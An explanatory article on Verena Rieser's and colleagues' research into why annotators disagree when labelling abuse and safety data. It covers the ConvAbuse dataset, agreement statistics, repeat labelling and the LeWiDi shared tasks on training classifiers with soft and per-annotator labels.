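# Verena Rieser on annotator disagreement in abuse and safety data

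## Why annotators disagree about abuse, and why Rieser's group kept every label

Verena Rieser is a computer scientist who studies conversational AI, the technology behind chatbots and voice assistants. She was a professor at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where she directed the natural language processing (NLP) lab. In April 2023 she moved to Google DeepMind, where she leads a team called VOICES ("voices of all in alignment"). She and colleagues including Gavin Abercrombie and Amanda Cercas Curry have worked on the problem that people who label the data behind abuse and safety filters often disagree. In the keynote lecture *Whose Gold?*, Rieser (2025) asked what follows if the "gold standard" of human feedback reflects conflicting views of what is good and safe.

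### From labels to a classifier

An abuse classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "abusive" and "not abusive". To build one, developers gather texts, write guidelines that define the categories, and ask people called annotators to label each text. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on most of the data, and the developers test the model against the labels on a portion they held back.

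Several annotators often label the same item, because one person may make a mistake or hold an unusual view. Most developers then combine those labels into one, usually by majority vote. This is called aggregation, and the result is a hard label, or gold label. A soft label keeps the share of annotators who chose each option. If two of three annotators call a message abusive, the hard label is "abusive" and the soft label is 67% "abusive" and 33% "not abusive". A message that all three called abusive gets the same hard label, so a model trained on hard labels cannot learn that annotators disagreed about the first message but not the second.

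A majority vote always discards the less popular view, as Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. They cite evidence that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. Someone from the group that a message targets may understand its context better than the other annotators and still be outvoted. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) show in *STABLEVAL* that when a single vote decides an item, dropping one annotator can flip the label, and that enough flips can change which AI system scores best in an evaluation.

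### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different annotators give the same item the same label. The raw percentage of matches is a poor measure of it. If nearly all messages are harmless, two people who label without reading will match most of the time. A widely used correction is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

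alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six of them. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0s and 6 are 1s. Pairing those labels at random would give mismatches about 44% of the time, and the observers mismatched 40% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.44, or about 0.1 (0.095 before rounding), so their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

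Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels. On an ordered scale, it treats a large gap between two labels as worse than a small one. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give Krippendorff's customary thresholds: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. Researchers usually take a poor score to mean that the annotators applied the scheme inconsistently or that the scheme is faulty. Whether that interpretation suits abuse data depends on why the annotators disagreed.

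### Views, ambiguity and mistakes

Label variation, meaning any difference between the labels given to one item, can come from mistakes, such as when an annotator loses focus or skips an instruction. It can also come from ambiguity in the message or the guidelines, which two careful people may read differently. Or the annotators may understand both in the same way but hold different views of what is abusive. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" only for plausible differences and treats errors separately. She avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that the competing labels cannot all be right.

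Each cause of disagreement needs its own remedy, but a majority vote treats them all the same way. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) discuss these causes and remedies for AI safety labels in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. Annotators asked to judge only a chatbot's reply may also judge the user's prompt, a mistake that training and quality control can reduce. A ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks the rule, and clearer wording can settle that. If annotators hold different values, someone has to deliberate about how to accommodate those differences.

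Ambiguity is hard to separate from values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that outputs should encourage "a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who makes it precise has to choose whose idea of brotherhood counts.

Annotators' mistakes are also hard to separate from their views, which Plank lists among the field's open problems. A lone dissenting label looks the same whether the annotator was careless or perceptive. As a partial check, Fleisig and colleagues mention adding control items on which no reasonable person would differ, and distrusting annotators who get those wrong. Knowing who the annotators are helps less than one might expect. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier work on hate speech in which race was an important predictor of disagreement but gender and education were not, and people's social media habits helped a good deal.

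Annotators also disagree on uncontroversial subjects. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of ovarian cancer slide grading in which agreement reached only 0.25 on kappa, another chance-corrected score.

### Keeping the labels, and choosing the question

Basile and colleagues gave the name perspectivism to the practice of keeping annotators' differing views instead of treating every departure from the majority as noise. In what they call the weak form, researchers collect many labels per item but may still combine them into one at the end. This includes having experts discuss an item and agree on a single label. In the strong form, researchers keep all the labels through training or testing. The simplest way is to repeat an item in the training data once for each label it received, so a message with two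 "abusive" votes and one "not abusive" vote appears three times.

Later usage differs slightly. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Rieser did not co-author, describes the weak form as collecting and analysing the individual labels, and the strong form as also training or testing models on them. These definitions are more useful for abuse data because they depend on whether the individual labels are kept.

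A researcher first has to decide what to ask annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, another paper without Rieser, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own views as in a survey, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a rule somebody else has written. A social media company needs prescriptive labels if its classifier is to enforce its content policy. Frenda and colleagues place perspectivist labelling on the descriptive side.

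To show how much the question put to annotators matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.20 among annotators who gave their personal view and 0.78 among those who applied detailed guidelines. The third group was asked the same question as the guidelines group but given only a short definition of hate speech, and its agreement was 0.15.

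That last result is a problem for anyone who gives annotators a one-paragraph definition and expects them to apply a common standard. It also means that agreement scores depend partly on the instructions. The 0.78 shows that detailed rules can get annotators to agree, but not that the rules are right. Nor can we tell from the 0.20 how much of the disagreement is sincere and how much is error, and Röttger and colleagues concede that agreement scores no longer measure data quality under the descriptive approach.

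### ConvAbuse

Rieser's group met these problems in their own dataset, *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), which contains 6,837 examples of what people typed or said to three conversational systems. ELIZA was a version of the 1966 program that imitates a psychotherapist. CarbonBot, on Facebook Messenger, tried to persuade travellers to buy carbon offsets for their flights. Alana v2 was a voice-based social chatbot that competed in Amazon's 2018 contest for university teams. Earlier abuse detectors were trained mainly on social media and Wikipedia comments, where the targets are other people. In ConvAbuse, 92% of the abuse was aimed at the system itself, and sexual harassment was the most common type. The researchers worried that abuse of female-sounding assistants imitates, and may reinforce, the harassment of women, but they did not argue that a chatbot itself can be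 wronged.

Eight gender studies students did the labelling, at least three to each example, and produced 20,710 ratings in all. They saw the user's message along with the turns just before it. Each first placed the message on a severity scale:

- +1: not abusive
- 0: ambiguous or unclear
- −1: impolite or mildly offensive
- −2: insulting or aggressive
- −3: strongly negative, with overt incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination

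For abusive messages, they then recorded the target (the system, a third person or a group), the directness (explicit or implicit) and the type. The eight types included sexism, sexual harassment, racism and attacks on intelligence, and a message could have several.

The procedure falls somewhere between Röttger and colleagues' two approaches. The students followed written guidelines, which the researchers revised over three rounds of trial labelling, and discussed examples with low agreement. But Cercas Curry and colleagues did not force them to agree, because they considered abuse subjective. They kept every annotator's labels because they agreed with critics of aggregation that a single "correct" label erases minority perspectives. They released the individual labels for ELIZA and CarbonBot but withheld Alana v2's conversations for privacy. The public part later served as a competition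 dataset.

Agreement varied a great deal from one kind of label to another:

| What annotators judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- |
| Abusive or not | 0.69 |
| Severity, on the five-point scale | 0.46 |
| Racism | 0.96 |
| Sexual harassment | 0.84 |
| Sexism | 0.63 |
| Explicit or implicit | 0.26 |

Cercas Curry and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate to substantial for most categories, but Krippendorff's customary thresholds are stricter. Of the four most troublesome labels, only the basic abuse label reaches even the "tentative" band, while severity, sexism and directness fall below it.

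The examples help explain the low score for directness. Some annotators may find abuse less explicit when it is phrased as a question ("are you stupid") or is sexually suggestive without using a sexual word ("call me big daddy"). Some read "wtf" as explicit abuse, while others read it as surprise or frustration rather than abuse. Much of this disagreement seems to come from ambiguity, since the annotators had to guess a stranger's tone from a line of text. Carelessness is a weaker explanation, because when the same students saw the examples again, they matched their own directness labels far more consistently than they had matched each other's.

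Sexism is a different case. The students agreed well on what counted as sexual harassment but disagreed about whether it is always sexist. Some held that it is, because it is rooted in misogyny, and the authors note that the EU's gender equality institute also calls sexual harassment "an extreme form of sexism". Others treated the two as separate, using "sexist" mainly for gendered slurs and "sexual harassment" for messages such as "I wanna see you naked". In the finished data, 47% of the examples labelled sexist were also labelled harassment, but only about 22% of those labelled harassment were also labelled sexist. A sentence in the guidelines could have ended the dispute and raised alpha, but it would have done so by adopting one side's theory of sexism. Oesterling and colleagues describe this blurred line between ambiguity and values.

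### What a majority vote would remove

At least one annotator gave an abusive label, from −1 to −3, to 27% of the examples. A majority did so for about 18.4% of the whole corpus: 18.3% of the training portion, 17.8% of the validation portion (which developers use to tune a model) and 19.3% of the test portion. A majority vote therefore removes the abusive label from roughly three in ten of the examples that received one, or nearly 600 messages. This estimate is calculated from the paper's published percentages and does not appear in the paper.

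Some of those lone flags are surely mistakes. Others will be sincere judgements about implicit abuse that the rest of the group missed or excused. The share of each is unknown, but keeping every label lets later researchers investigate it. If only the majority vote were kept, they couldn't distinguish a message that one student found abusive from one that nobody did.

Scoring a classifier against individual labels instead of majority labels had little effect on its overall score. Rieser's group trained several models on the corpus and scored each one both ways. They used macro F1, which combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and averages the result over the abusive and non-abusive classes so that the rare class counts as much as the common one. The best model in 2021 was BERT, a language model from Google, which scored 88.9 against majority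 labels and 87.9 against individual ones.

The one-point gap is weak evidence that aggregation hardly matters, because most of the examples are easy. No annotator gave an abusive label to 73% of them, and on those the two ways of scoring give nearly the same result. Bonagiri and colleagues, who reused the ELIZA and CarbonBot conversations with the scale merged into three levels, likewise describe agreement on them as relatively high compared with a benchmark of preferences between chatbot answers, though they counted "ambiguous" as not abusive, which makes agreement easier. On the harder task of naming the type of abuse, BERT scored 73.4 against aggregated labels but only 49.5 against individual ones, though part of that drop may reflect how few examples some types had.

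The annotators were also a narrow group. Six of the eight students were women and two were non-binary; seven were white, all were aged 19 to 21, and all but one came mainly from the United Kingdom. Cercas Curry and colleagues deliberately chose people who knew the subject and belonged to the groups that such abuse usually targets, and recruiting locally made it easier to watch for distress. As a result, the corpus preserves disagreements within one fairly uniform group. The researchers acknowledge that the perspectives in a model can be only as varied as those in its data.

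ConvAbuse is also limited by its number of labels per example, which averages three. Röttger and colleagues think it takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds, to represent opinion about a single item. With three labels, the share of annotators who call a message abusive can only be none, a third, two thirds or all, and replacing one student annotator with another can move it from one value to the next.

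## Whether the same person gives the same label twice

More labels per message would show more precisely how opinion divides, but not whether each annotator would give the same label again. Someone who calls "wtf" abusive today may not do so in two weeks. To measure this, researchers give annotators the same items again after a gap and count how often each person repeats the earlier label. This is called intra-annotator agreement, or stability. Agreement between different people is called inter-annotator agreement, or reliability.

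Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed using the two measures together to work out why annotators disagree. They posted the paper in January 2023 with the results section empty, as a public record of what they planned to test. The same three researchers, joined by Tanvi Dinkar and Cercas Curry, published the finished version in November 2025 (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025).

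### A rare measurement

In September 2022 the researchers searched the anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main archive. Of more than 80,000 papers, 56 (about 0.07%) reported intra-annotator agreement. The percentage exaggerates the neglect, because many of the papers involve no human labelling, but 56 is still very few, and there was no upward trend between 2005 and 2022. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and only one, ConvAbuse, was about abuse.

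Many of these papers may have measured annotators' memory as much as their consistency. Fifteen gave too little information to work out the gap between the two rounds, and in most of the others the annotators saw the repeats in the same session as the originals. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the gap grew, so they chose a gap of two weeks. They also found that researchers who explained why they collected repeat labels usually wanted to check the annotators' work, and that none suggested an inconsistent answer might be valid or informative.

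Repeat labelling is still rare. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects. Very few had measured whether annotators gave the same label twice, and one said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

### The reliability-stability matrix

Suppose four annotators judge whether a message is offensive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and answer 1, 1, 0, 0. Two weeks later they judge it again. If they answer 1, 1, 0, 0 again, no one has changed their mind, and the split looks like a difference of opinion. If they answer 0, 1, 1, 0, the first and third annotators have changed their minds, and the message looks ambiguous. The soft label is 50% "offensive" every time. Researchers with only one round of labels therefore can't distinguish the two cases, even if the dataset keeps every annotator's answer.

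Abercrombie and colleagues generalise this into a matrix with four cells:

| | Annotators repeat their own labels | Annotators change their own labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Annotators agree with each other** | Straightforward item, good labels | Systematic errors, or a change in values |
| **Annotators disagree with each other** | Differing views | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor labels |

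They expected the top right cell to be nearly empty. An item would land there if its labels were, for example, 1, 1, 1, 1 in the first round and 0, 0, 0, 0 in the second. This might happen if spammers filled in the answers or if public attitudes changed between the rounds, as they did after #MeToo. The bottom right cell is harder to interpret because it combines ambiguous messages with careless annotators. These problems need different remedies, and repeat labels alone can't distinguish them.

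A simple probability calculation, which the researchers do not use themselves, helps in interpreting the scores. If every annotator calls a message offensive with the same probability p, independently each time, two labels match with probability p² + (1 − p)², whether they come from one person or two. Only lasting differences between people can raise agreement within annotators above agreement between them. The gap between the two scores therefore matters more for the matrix than the level of either.

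### What the experiment found

The experiment covered four tasks, with 50 items each. Annotators identified offensive language and judged sentiment, two social tasks that researchers usually assume to be subjective. They also decided whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment) and whether an expression refers to something (anaphora), two linguistic tasks that are supposedly more objective. Sixteen annotators finished both rounds, which were two weeks apart.

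Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time, and individuals agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time. For offensive language, the figures were 68.3% and 74.4%. Annotators therefore contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items and were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with each other. On the simple model above, individuals' inconsistency would account for about three quarters of the disagreement between people (25.8% compared with 33.3%). This is a rough estimate from the published percentages, and with 16 annotators it could easily be inaccurate.

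Two features of the design limit what these percentages mean. Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had often disagreed, so 74.2% is not an estimate of how consistent people are on ordinary data. Raw percentages also include matches that would happen by luck, so the paper's appendix gives Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected score for two sets of labels:

| Task | Kappa between annotators | Kappa within annotators |
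| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive language | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Textual entailment | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Anaphora | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Overall | 0.04 | 0.23 |

Agreement between annotators was close to chance, partly because the items were chosen to be contentious. Annotators agreed more with their own earlier labels, but this agreement was still low, averaging 0.23 overall, and it varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

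Kappa within annotators was highest for entailment and lowest for sentiment. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that social tasks would be more subjective, meaning that people would disagree with each other but stick to their own labels.

### The test that failed

The matrix is useful only if its cells correspond to real differences between items. If they do, annotators should have repeated their own labels more often on subjective items than on ambiguous ones. To check this, the researchers asked experts to mark items as "subjective", "ambiguous" or "straightforward", and compared those judgements with the agreement scores.

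The experts' categories did not explain the scores (p = 0.26). Even if the categories had nothing to do with agreement, a pattern at least this strong would turn up about a quarter of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The experts also barely agreed with each other on which category an item belonged in.

That second result makes the first hard to interpret. If experts can't agree on which items are subjective, their labels are a poor standard, and even a perfect measure of subjectivity might fail to match them. So the experiment does not refute the matrix, but there is still no evidence that the matrix sorts items correctly. The experiment also suggests that reasonable people may differ on whether an item is subjective or ambiguous.

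There is also a risk of circularity here. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that researchers treat label variation as evidence that a task is subjective, then use the task's supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is legitimate. Avoiding this requires outside evidence about the items, which the experts failed to supply. Harvey and colleagues still recommend repeat labelling to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity. The case for using it to find unreliable labels is stronger, because a label that the same annotator would change is a weak basis for training a classifier, whatever the reason for the change.

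### Repeat labels for hate speech and chatbot abuse

Another experiment, which Rieser did not work on, avoided the problem of hand-picked disagreements by using 96 texts from an existing hate speech test set. For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) recruited native German speakers who were fluent in English, gave them a one-sentence definition of hateful speech, and asked them to label the texts twice, two to eight weeks apart. Of the 28 who finished, the researchers kept the 22 who passed every attention check.

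These annotators repeated their own labels 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49) and agreed with each other 64.2% of the time (kappa 0.29). So this much instability also occurs on items that weren't chosen for being contentious. Consistency varied widely between annotators, from 91.6% of labels repeated to only 20%. Choosing at random between the two options would repeat about 50% of labels, so the 20% looks more like someone mixing up the answers in one of the rounds than wavering.

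Half of the texts came back in the other language, and annotators repeated their labels on 76.9% of them, against 72.3% of the texts that stayed in the same language. The researchers had expected the change of language to reduce consistency, because earlier research had found that people judge moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language and feel swearwords less strongly. Eight of the 22 annotators were less consistent when the language changed. The researchers suspect that 96 texts are too few to separate a language effect from other causes of label changes.

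In the same study, individuals tended to change their minds on the texts that divided the group (the correlation was 0.62), so the two sides of the matrix are far from independent. The majority label was much steadier than individual labels, staying the same for 88.4% of the texts. This supports aggregation, because some of the individual changes cancel out in a vote, but the majority label of 22 people still changed on about one text in nine.

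ConvAbuse tells a different story. The gender studies students labelled 10% of the data a second time, and Cercas Curry and colleagues found them much more consistent with themselves than with each other:

| What annotators judged | Between annotators (alpha) | Within annotators (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive or not | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Severity | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Type of abuse | 0.79 | 0.89 |
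| Target | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Explicit or implicit | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The gaps here are wide. By the same rough calculation, students changing their own labels would account for a little over a third of the disagreement about whether a message was abusive, and about the same for directness. The comparison is loose because alpha and kappa are different statistics and the appendix doesn't give the time between rounds. If the students relabelled soon afterwards, memory would have helped them repeat their labels. Their training, detailed guidelines and closer supervision should also have made their labels steadier, as should the fact that most of the messages were easy.

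Cercas Curry and colleagues took the directness scores as a sign that the task is highly subjective, and the scores would fall under the same category in the matrix. But one of the examples, "Call me big daddy", is open to more than one reading, and a person may settle on the same reading every time. An ambiguous message can therefore produce the same stable split between annotators that, under the matrix, is put down to differing views.

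### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

You can't tell from a changed label why the annotator changed it. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked annotators for their reasons and had them review those reasons later. Rieser was not involved in this work, which is about textual entailment.

Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

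In one example, the first sentence stated that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because the text mentioned cents, not dollars. On review, the same annotator rejected that explanation, presumably because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a majority of them would have approved a label that its own author no longer supported.

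The annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations, but 37.6% of the items had at least one label that counted as an error. Removing the rejected labels raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but considerable disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item. These results suggest that errors and legitimate differences often occur in the same item, so it would be a mistake to sort whole items into "noisy" and "subjective". *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a similar finding for people's preferences between AI answers. In two datasets, annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

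The review also has weaknesses. Annotators saw their colleagues' reasons alongside their own, so some may have changed their minds because of a good argument, which doesn't necessarily mean their first answer was a mistake. It is also unclear how well the method would work for abuse, because it is harder for annotators to be wrong about whether they find something insulting than about an inference about prices.

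### Separating the causes statistically

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from survey research, where statisticians have long separated people's true answers from errors in recording them. They treat the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as the product of five quantities. One, μ_j, is the interpretation that annotators share. They illustrate the other four with invented judgements of offensiveness:

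- **δ_ij, a personal interpretation:** One annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does.
- **β_j, the difficulty of the item:** "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic, and neither annotator can settle on an answer.
- **ρ_i, an annotator's general tendency:** Two annotators both consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it, as in "Whatever you say, boss."
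- **σ_ijt, a momentary lapse:** An annotator gives the wrong answer once, perhaps because of tiredness, and the right one next time.

The annotator who keeps missing sarcasm gives the same label twice and disagrees with a colleague, so the reliability-stability matrix would classify the disagreement as a difference of view. But both hold the same view, and one of them keeps making the same mistake. Repeat labels can't reveal that, but a review like Weber-Genzel and colleagues' might, if the annotator notices the sarcasm the second time.

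Chew and colleagues tested the model on the *VariErr* data using two definitions of error. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, items differed more than annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted labels that their own author later rejected, annotators differed greatly (1.19) and items hardly at all (0.05). They also found that certain pairs of annotators accepted each other's explanations more often than their general strictness would predict.

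Chew and colleagues conclude that this task fits a model of individual truths better than one with a single right answer. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from four annotators and, in their last analysis, the differences between items (0.97) were nearly as large as those between annotators (1.08). They also acknowledge that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples. They have not yet tried the model on real judgements of offensiveness, and few datasets contain the repeat labels and reviews that a full test would need.

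## Training and scoring classifiers on disagreement: the workshop and the shared task

Most datasets contain only one round of labels, so developers usually train classifiers without knowing how much of the disagreement is error. Since 2022, researchers who want to use the disagreement anyway have met at the NLPerspectives workshop. Rieser co-organised the first edition, in Marseille in June 2022, and co-edited its proceedings. In *1st Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*, Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues (2022) say they wanted to preserve annotators' different views at every stage, from collecting labels to training and evaluating models. They also planned a shared repository of datasets with individual annotators' labels.

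Abercrombie and Valerio Basile of the University of Turin have helped to organise all five editions so far. Rieser is not among the organisers or editors in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2023), *3rd Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2024) or *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2025). Her name is also absent from the call for papers for the May 2026 edition, *5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP at LREC 2026* (Frenda, 2026).

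### The 2023 competition

Rieser also co-organised the second edition of Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a shared task, or competition, in which teams build systems for the same data and are all scored in the same way. Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) describe it in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*. The first edition, in 2021, included both language and image tasks and drew few entries. The second covered only subjective language tasks. Thirty teams submitted predictions, and 13 of them also wrote papers about their systems.

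The teams worked with four datasets:

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Labels per item | Items with full agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HS-Brexit | Hate speech in English tweets about immigration and Brexit | 1,120 | 6 | 69% |
| ArMIS | Misogyny and sexism in Arabic tweets | 943 | 3 | 65% |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse of two chatbots | 4,050 | 3 or more | 86% |
| MD-Agreement | Offensive language in English tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19 | 10,753 | 5 | 42% |

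The annotators differed widely between datasets. HS-Brexit had six annotators: three Muslim immigrants to the UK and a control group of three other people. ArMIS had three, who described themselves as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. MD-Agreement had more than 800 crowd workers, who labelled tweets that the dataset's creators had picked as likely to divide people.

An appendix to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) cites a later study of why annotators disagreed about the MD-Agreement test tweets. The study attributed less than 1% of the disagreement to sloppiness, about 15% to missing information, 20% to ambiguity and over 65% to subjective judgement. The organisers take this as confirmation that the disagreement is genuine. But somebody had to infer these reasons from the tweets and labels, and experts barely agreed with each other when Abercrombie and colleagues asked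 them to make a similar distinction.

### Scoring a soft label

The organisers ranked teams mainly by cross-entropy, which compares a model's probabilities with the soft label. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of annotators who chose "not offensive" and "offensive", and q₀ and q₁ are the model's probabilities for those labels, then

cross-entropy = −(p₀ ln q₀ + p₁ ln q₁).

Lower cross-entropy scores are better. In MD-Agreement, five annotators labelled a tweet about Germans being the worst tourists as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 1 means offensive. A model that predicts 60% "offensive" scores −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6), or 0.67. A model that predicts 99% scores −(0.4 ln 0.01 + 0.6 ln 0.99), or 1.85. Both models give the correct hard label, so a measure based on hard labels would score them equally.

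A perfect prediction for that tweet still scores 0.67, because the lowest possible score is the entropy of the soft label, a measure of how divided the annotators were. The entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if they split four to one and 0.67 if they split three to two. A dataset with more disagreement therefore has a higher minimum, so scores on different datasets are not comparable.

The best scores in 2023 were almost identical, at 0.469 on ArMIS and 0.472 on MD-Agreement. But if the test items resemble the rest of the data, the published agreement rates imply that the lowest possible score was roughly 0.22 on ArMIS and 0.34 on MD-Agreement. On that estimate, which the organisers do not give, the best ArMIS systems were about twice as far from a perfect score as the best MD-Agreement systems.

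Cross-entropy also penalises overconfidence much more than caution. Suppose 80% of annotators call a message offensive. Predicting 60% raises the score 0.09 above its minimum, while predicting 99% raises it 0.43, although the two errors are about the same size. The organisers' baseline, which always predicted the most common label with complete certainty, scored 7.385 on MD-Agreement.

### Ways to train on disagreement

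Ordinary training pushes a model's probability for the majority label towards 100%. The simplest alternative is soft-loss training, which uses the soft label as the target and minimises the cross-entropy between it and the model's output. For the tweet about tourists, the loss is lowest when the model gives the majority label a probability of 60%. Soft-loss training doesn't require knowing who gave which label, but the model learns only how divided the annotators were.

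Other methods model each annotator separately. A team can train one model per annotator and combine their predictions, as the University at Buffalo did for HS-Brexit and ArMIS, where everyone had labelled every item. A version that needs less computation, which Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed in 2022, uses one shared model with a separate output layer for each annotator. The shared part learns from all the labels, and each output layer learns from one person's.

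A third option is an annotator embedding, a list of numbers that represents one annotator's labelling habits. The model receives it along with the text, so it can predict different labels for different people. The Buffalo team used embeddings for ConvAbuse, where each student had labelled only some of the messages. They also added a component to represent supposed discussions between annotators, and this component improved the results considerably.

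Leonardelli and colleagues found that systems using information about annotators, or extra layers of labels, generally did better, but the competition did not show which method is best. The top two teams both used soft-loss training, but so did some of the worst. Leonardelli and colleagues could not explain why the top seven systems did best, because they had no papers from those teams and only partial descriptions of three of the systems.

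The best scores were as follows, with F1 measuring how well a system predicted the hard labels:

| Dataset | Best cross-entropy | Best F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HS-Brexit | 0.235 | 93.3 |
| ArMIS | 0.469 | 84.8 |
| ConvAbuse | 0.185 | 94.9 |
| MD-Agreement | 0.472 | 84.7 |

The systems did much worse on divided items than these F1 scores suggest. Leonardelli and colleagues examined the 14 best systems and found that their hard predictions were wrong 46% of the time on the items that split annotators most evenly. That is little better than chance, but the labels explain part of the error. When annotators tied, the organisers had chosen the hard label at random, so no model could be expected to get more than half of those items right. Where one vote decided the label, the result might also have changed if the same people had labelled the item again.

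The systems' errors on clear-cut items are more worrying for safety. When at least 80% of annotators called an item harmless, the 14 systems predicted about the right level of agreement 84% of the time. When at least 80% called it harmful, the systems did so only 45% of the time, because their predictions leaned towards "harmless".

### Modelling each annotator

Heriot-Watt's Interaction Lab entered the competition as iLab. Rieser was the last author of its paper, and she and Abercrombie were also organisers of the competition. In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023) used the design with one output layer per annotator, built on BERT. They trained the model to predict each annotator's labels, then calculated the soft label from those predictions.

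The entry ranked 20th among the 30 teams. In the team's own tests, it did worse on all four datasets, by both measures, than a BERT model with a single output. On ConvAbuse, for example, its cross-entropy was 0.50, against 0.37 for the simpler model.

Vitsakis and colleagues had expected trouble with MD-Agreement, because it had an average of only about 66 labels per annotator, and 91% of the annotators were missing from at least one of the training, validation and test portions. The trouble with ArMIS was a surprise, because its three annotators had distinct political outlooks and had all labelled every tweet, which should have suited the method. The researchers suspected that 657 training tweets were too few, since Davani and colleagues had used datasets of 30,000 to 60,000 items. They also suspected that adding up the annotators' errors during training had pulled the shared part of the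 model in conflicting directions.

The researchers still preferred their approach, because a soft label records how much people disagree but not who holds which view. If one annotator in five recognises abuse that the others miss, the soft label is 20% "abusive", and an accurate model learns to treat the message as probably harmless. With separate predictions, whoever runs the system can give that annotator more weight. They called for new measures that would give models credit for capturing individual views. They also acknowledged that someone could use the same model to manipulate which views appear.

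This is a good argument about what a classifier should preserve, but the results don't show that iLab's model preserved it. The team's results table compares hard and soft labels but doesn't report how accurately the model predicted each annotator. If the model predicts the minority badly, a decision maker can't use its predictions to amplify minority views. The paper attributes the model's low ranking to its focus on individual perspectives, but the other explanations the paper gives, too little data and conflicting training signals, are at least as plausible.

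### Scoring individuals in 2025

The third LeWiDi competition, held with NLPerspectives in November 2025, supplied such a measure. Rieser was not an organiser. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks: predicting the soft label for each item and predicting the label each annotator gave.

They replaced cross-entropy with measures that give a perfect prediction a score of 0. For most unordered labels, they used Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For the tweet about tourists, a prediction of 60% "offensive" would score 0 and one of 99% would score 0.78. On ordered scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the labels are. For individual annotators, they measured how often or by how much the predicted label was wrong.

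The four new datasets covered sarcasm, irony in nine languages, paraphrases and textual entailment; none was about abuse. The entailment dataset used labels from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' *VariErr* data. Fifteen teams took part and nine wrote papers.

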